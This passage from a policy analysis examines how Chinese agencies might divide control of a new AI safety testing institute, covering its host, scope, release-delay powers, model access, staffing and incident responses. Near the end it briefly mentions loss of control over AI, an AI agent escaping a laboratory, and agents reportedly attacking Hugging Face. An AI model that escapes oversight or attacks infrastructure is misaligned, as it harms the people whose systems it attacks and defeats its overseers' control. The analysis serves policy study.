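No agency has said publicly what it would accept in a new institution, so outsiders can only infer each agency's position from its current powers and its officials' statements about AI.

The CAC would lose the most if another agency hosted the new institute, because it would no longer be the only body able to keep an AI service off the market. It could quietly block the arrangement by refusing to include the new tests in its filing procedure. If the CAC hosted the institute, MIIT could lose control over CAICT's testing work. MIIT could keep its engineers out of the institute, leaving the CAC with authority but too few specialists.

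The CAC could host the institute and pay CAICT to run many of the tests, with a deputy director from MIIT to look after the ministry's interests. The NDRC would also need something, since it reportedly supervises CnAISDA and coordinates AI policy. It might accept a formal role in setting the institute's yearly priorities, which would give it a public mandate it does not have today.

Scope may be easier to settle than the choice of host. If the institute dealt only with frontier risk, the CAC could keep content security, and foreign specialists would have less reason to worry about helping Chinese censors. But the CAC now considers frontier risk its concern too. In *What the West Has Not Understood about AI Safety in China* (2026), Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, describes a report on frontier AI risks, linked to the CAC and published in September 2026. The risks it covers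 range from attacks on energy, transport and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it recommends evaluating systems before deployment.

The Ministry of State Security could object to a narrow scope for a different reason. Its minister, Chen Yixin, put political security first among the risks of AI, and Sacks quotes him describing the threat as "cognitive warfare". Persuasion would be a hard case because Shanghai AI Laboratory tests it as a frontier risk, but a model that can change people's political opinions would also concern the censors and the security services.

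The agencies could deal with such cases by writing a list of risks instead of relying on the word *anquan*. The list might assign cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control to the institute and leave political persuasion to the CAC. The agencies could agree on an ambiguous mandate more quickly, but each would then interpret it in its own favour.

### The power to require tests and delay releases

The existing bodies would find it hardest to agree on the power to delay a release, because delays would hurt specific companies and the agencies that support them. The NDRC and MIIT would risk slower progress on AI+ and on industrial plans. The NDRC could object on economic grounds when it reviews new regulations, and MIIT could refuse to co-sign them. Developers would presumably lobby both.

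On 29 June 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification in science and technology. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation to control the release of models. That may be right, but rules on testing and certification could also be voluntary, and MIIT already uses certification.

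According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the power to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. The ministries would then not have to fight over who holds that power. But a technical finding would have to reach very senior people before anyone could act on it, so this arrangement would suit a rare emergency better than a routine release.

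The NDRC has suggested measures that might make supervision more acceptable to companies, though it did not refer to frontier models. National Business Daily's *How to Respond to AI Job-Displacement Risks?* (2026) reports that at the commission's November press conference, Wang Ruomeng promised transition periods for new rules, clear standards and support for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. He also wanted government departments to recognise one another's supervision results.

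Mutual recognition of test results could be a valuable concession to developers. A developer might accept a demanding test for cyberattack abilities if the CAC, MIIT and the police all agreed to use the result instead of running their own tests. Each agency would give up some control but need fewer staff for testing. A fixed deadline for decisions would further reduce the burden on developers, since a company could plan around a 30-day delay more easily than an open-ended one.

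Protection from lawsuits could be another concession. Sacks reports that in September the Supreme People's Court held that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. The National Data Administration's draft would let companies reduce or remove their liability by citing reasonable measures they had taken. If courts treated a passed safety test the same way, developers would have a reason to ask for one. Regulators would have to limit the protection so that companies remained responsible for dangers the test did not cover.

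All this still lacks a legal basis. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) confirmed on 4 November that China had no national law devoted to AI. The State Council put faster work on such a law on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The same agenda covers data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, and different agencies lead on these. The law could therefore settle who tests frontier models, but its drafters could easily leave that point vague to finish the rest.

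### Access to models and classified information

Testers would need access to models before release, preferably without the safeguards. Developers would risk exposing their most valuable property, possibly to competitors, because some Chinese testers, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also build models. A private company may not want BAAI's researchers to examine its unreleased weights, so it could ask testers to work on its own machines and ask for a ban on using test results in competing research.

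Wang said that developers and operators should also disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. In the published account, he did not name the agency that would receive the reports. Several agencies would probably want the role, because the one that received the reports would know more about dangerous models than any other.

MOFCOM's export registration already covers licences to use a model's weights abroad and changes to foreign control, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A safety institute could use the registration records to find out which powerful models were about to leave China. MOFCOM has no known testing staff, so it might share the records if the institute helped it measure models against the export thresholds.

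Testers also need information that the security agencies hold. Knowing which methods foreign attackers use and which flaws remain unpatched would help them judge whether a model gives real help with a cyberattack. The Ministry of State Security, the police and the military could each refuse to share this information on grounds of secrecy, and a civilian institute could not compel them.

The security agencies would probably want something in return for sharing secret material, such as early notice of any software flaw that a model discovered. Developers and foreign institutes might then share less with the new institute if they expected intelligence officers to see the results first. Alternatively, specialists with security clearance could consult the secret material and tell the institute only whether a result was alarming. This would protect the agencies' sources, but the institute would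 have to trust a judgement that it could not check.

### The right to speak abroad

A new institute would want to exchange test methods with its foreign counterparts, which would affect the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), the trade officials under He Lifeng and the Tsinghua experts at the centre of CnAISDA. The MFA could hinder foreign contacts by insisting on approving each one. It also has a growing claim to a role in AI safety. A Chinese white paper on arms control in November 2025 described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", according to AI Safety in China.

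The NDRC has also begun to speak on these matters. Sina Finance reports that Wang told the November press conference that several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide that year and that a Chinese model had helped in the response to one of them. He called for countries to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response. Wang, an official in charge of high-technology industry, was describing much the same work that the planned incident channel with the United States would do.

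Responsibility for foreign contacts looks easier to settle than the other points, because the work divides naturally. Diplomats could keep negotiating agreements, the institute could discuss test methods on topics the Ministry of Foreign Affairs had approved in advance, and CnAISDA could keep hosting conferences. Urgent warnings would be the exception, because an engineer may understand a danger hours before a diplomat is authorized to discuss it.

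### Money and staff

New posts are scarce. The 2023 reorganisation cut the staff quotas of central government departments by 5 per cent and kept the recovered posts for priority work. An AI safety institute could qualify, but other agencies have their own priorities for those posts. If the institute took posts from CAICT or CNCERT instead, those bodies would lose experienced people, and MIIT or the CAC could offer the staff they valued least.

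Secondment would meet less resistance, because the home agency would keep the post and expect the person to return. But it would leave the testers dependent on the ministries that promote them. The institute would be in a stronger position to tell MIIT that a leading Chinese model was dangerous if its engineers did not need MIIT for their next job.

A public institution may have an advantage in recruitment. In their October 2026 guidelines, the Party and State Council allowed research institutions of this type to adopt more flexible management and promised pay systems that reward knowledge. But a state institute probably could not match what AI companies pay. Fees from the companies would help fund salaries but make the institute depend on the firms it tested.

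Testing also requires a lot of computing power. The NDRC could supply it through the national computing network, which would give it influence over the institute. Giving it this role might be one of the easier ways to win its consent. But the NDRC could later slow an inconvenient test by giving the machines to someone else, unless the agreement reserved a fixed amount of computing time for the institute.

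### The guidelines of October 2026

*Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) is the Chinese leadership's latest instruction on AI monitoring. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued these guidelines jointly, and Xinhua published them on 9 October. "New quality productive forces" is Xi Jinping's term for growth based on advanced technology. Most of the 19 measures concern research, industry, energy, finance and skills.

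The tenth measure, on carrying out AI+ in full, mentions AI phones, humanoid robots, computing power and pilot bases for industry. Its last sentence, the only one on AI monitoring, calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The fifteenth measure, on regulating markets, adds that the authorities should strengthen the governance of AI and biology. It also calls for more joint supervision across departments but fewer on-site inspections.

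Neither measure names a responsible body. The passage on implementation is addressed to all regions and "relevant departments", under the unified leadership of the Party's Central Committee. Another part of the document says officials will be held accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026), but the sentence on AI monitoring includes no such warning.

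Based on the text, the NDRC has the best claim to the work, because the sentence on monitoring is part of the AI+ measure, which the NDRC leads. Its officials also explained the guidelines to the press. In *NDRC: AI Is the Core Support for New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), from the news service Jingwei, they repeated that sentence and added that China should hurry to complete its laws, policies and ethical standards for AI. They did not say whether the NDRC or another body would be responsible for the monitoring system.

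The CAC could answer that it already runs the filing procedure and receives reports of cybersecurity incidents. The Ministry of State Security could point out that its minister had asked for a monitoring platform a month earlier. The wording would allow any of these bodies to lead, but also allow them to build separate systems.

Leaders have made similar requests several times since the Third Plenum without choosing an agency. AI safety entered the Five-Year Plan for the first time in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). This repetition suggests that the leadership probably still has the subject in mind. It may be waiting for the AI law or the next reorganisation, or it may not think the danger great enough to justify moving powers from one agency to another.

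### Bargaining or a decision from the top

The agencies could reach a limited agreement without creating a new one. The CAC might draft a rule that adds tests for cyberattack and weapons abilities to the filing procedure, for MIIT, MOST, the NDRC and the police to co-sign. The CAC could begin with a technical standard while the others negotiated the rest.

But each signatory could weaken the text, as probably happened with the 2023 measures on generative AI. MIIT might ask for the tests to apply only to services offered to the public, which would exempt research and published weights. The NDRC might replace a power to delay releases with a duty to "take appropriate measures". Bargaining among equals would probably produce better testing and information sharing, but no clear power to stop a dangerous model.

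A decision from the top could settle which body hosts the new institution, what rank it holds and whether it can delay a model's release. In practice, only Xi or the Politburo Standing Committee as a whole could comfortably overrule the CAC and the science and planning agencies together. But building the skill to do the work would take longer than assigning it. The agencies that lost would still control most of the testers, the secret information and much of the computing power, and they could be slow to share them.

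A new institution would probably require both a top-level decision and negotiation among the agencies. Leaders might choose the host and set a deadline, then leave the agencies to negotiate the list of duties and the testing procedures. The National Data Administration seems to have been created in roughly this way, although the negotiations behind it are not public. If the agencies had already prepared an agreement, the top-level decision would be easier, because leaders could approve it instead of designing one themselves.

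Officials have a reason to wait until after the 2027 congress, because they do not yet know which leaders will be above them. An agency that expects a stronger patron has little incentive to concede now. Before the congress, the safest concessions are ones an agency could reverse, such as a pilot project or a temporary exchange of staff. The larger questions of rank and legal power fit more naturally into the reorganisation due in 2028, or into the AI law if the drafters finish it first.

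### What a serious incident would change

Chinese regulation often follows a domestic incident. Sacks cites Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan, where taxi drivers who feared for their livelihoods protested and drew the leadership's attention. She argues that to keep its authority, the Party has to show some response to public demands. An AI accident that closed a Chinese hospital would create much stronger pressure to put somebody in charge.

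The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can lead the state to join expertise more closely to authority. When the outbreak began, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, a public institution, had scientific expertise but little administrative power. In May 2021, outside the usual cycle of reorganisations, the government opened a National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which took charge of the centre. Even after a disaster on that scale, the change took well over a year, and the new agency remained under the National Health Commission.

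The security services could gain the most from an incident. If an AI system run from abroad attacked Chinese infrastructure, the Ministry of State Security and the police would investigate, and they could argue that the whole subject should stay secret. In February 2014, about eight months after Edward Snowden began to reveal American surveillance, the Party set up the leading group that later became the cyberspace commission. Officials had other reasons for creating it, but the disclosures made stronger party control over networks easier to justify.

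The outcome would depend heavily on the kind of incident. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory by accident would expose the lack of testing before release, which would favour the CAC or a civilian institute. A foreign attack would favour State Security. A political deepfake that spread widely would probably lead to stricter content rules without improving frontier testing.

Foreign incidents have so far not been enough to get a body named to run China's monitoring system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the guidelines issued that October still named none. Chinese officials also drew different lessons from the year's events. Chen used the hacking abilities of American models to argue for party leadership and stronger security reviews, while Wang used the incidents to argue for international cooperation.

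Asia Society doubts that one event will focus attention on AI's risks as the first nuclear test did for nuclear weapons, because private companies are developing AI in many places at once and using it for many purposes. A series of smaller accidents may be more likely. Each agency could handle the accidents in its own field, and the leadership might never face a failure large enough to make it choose among the agencies.
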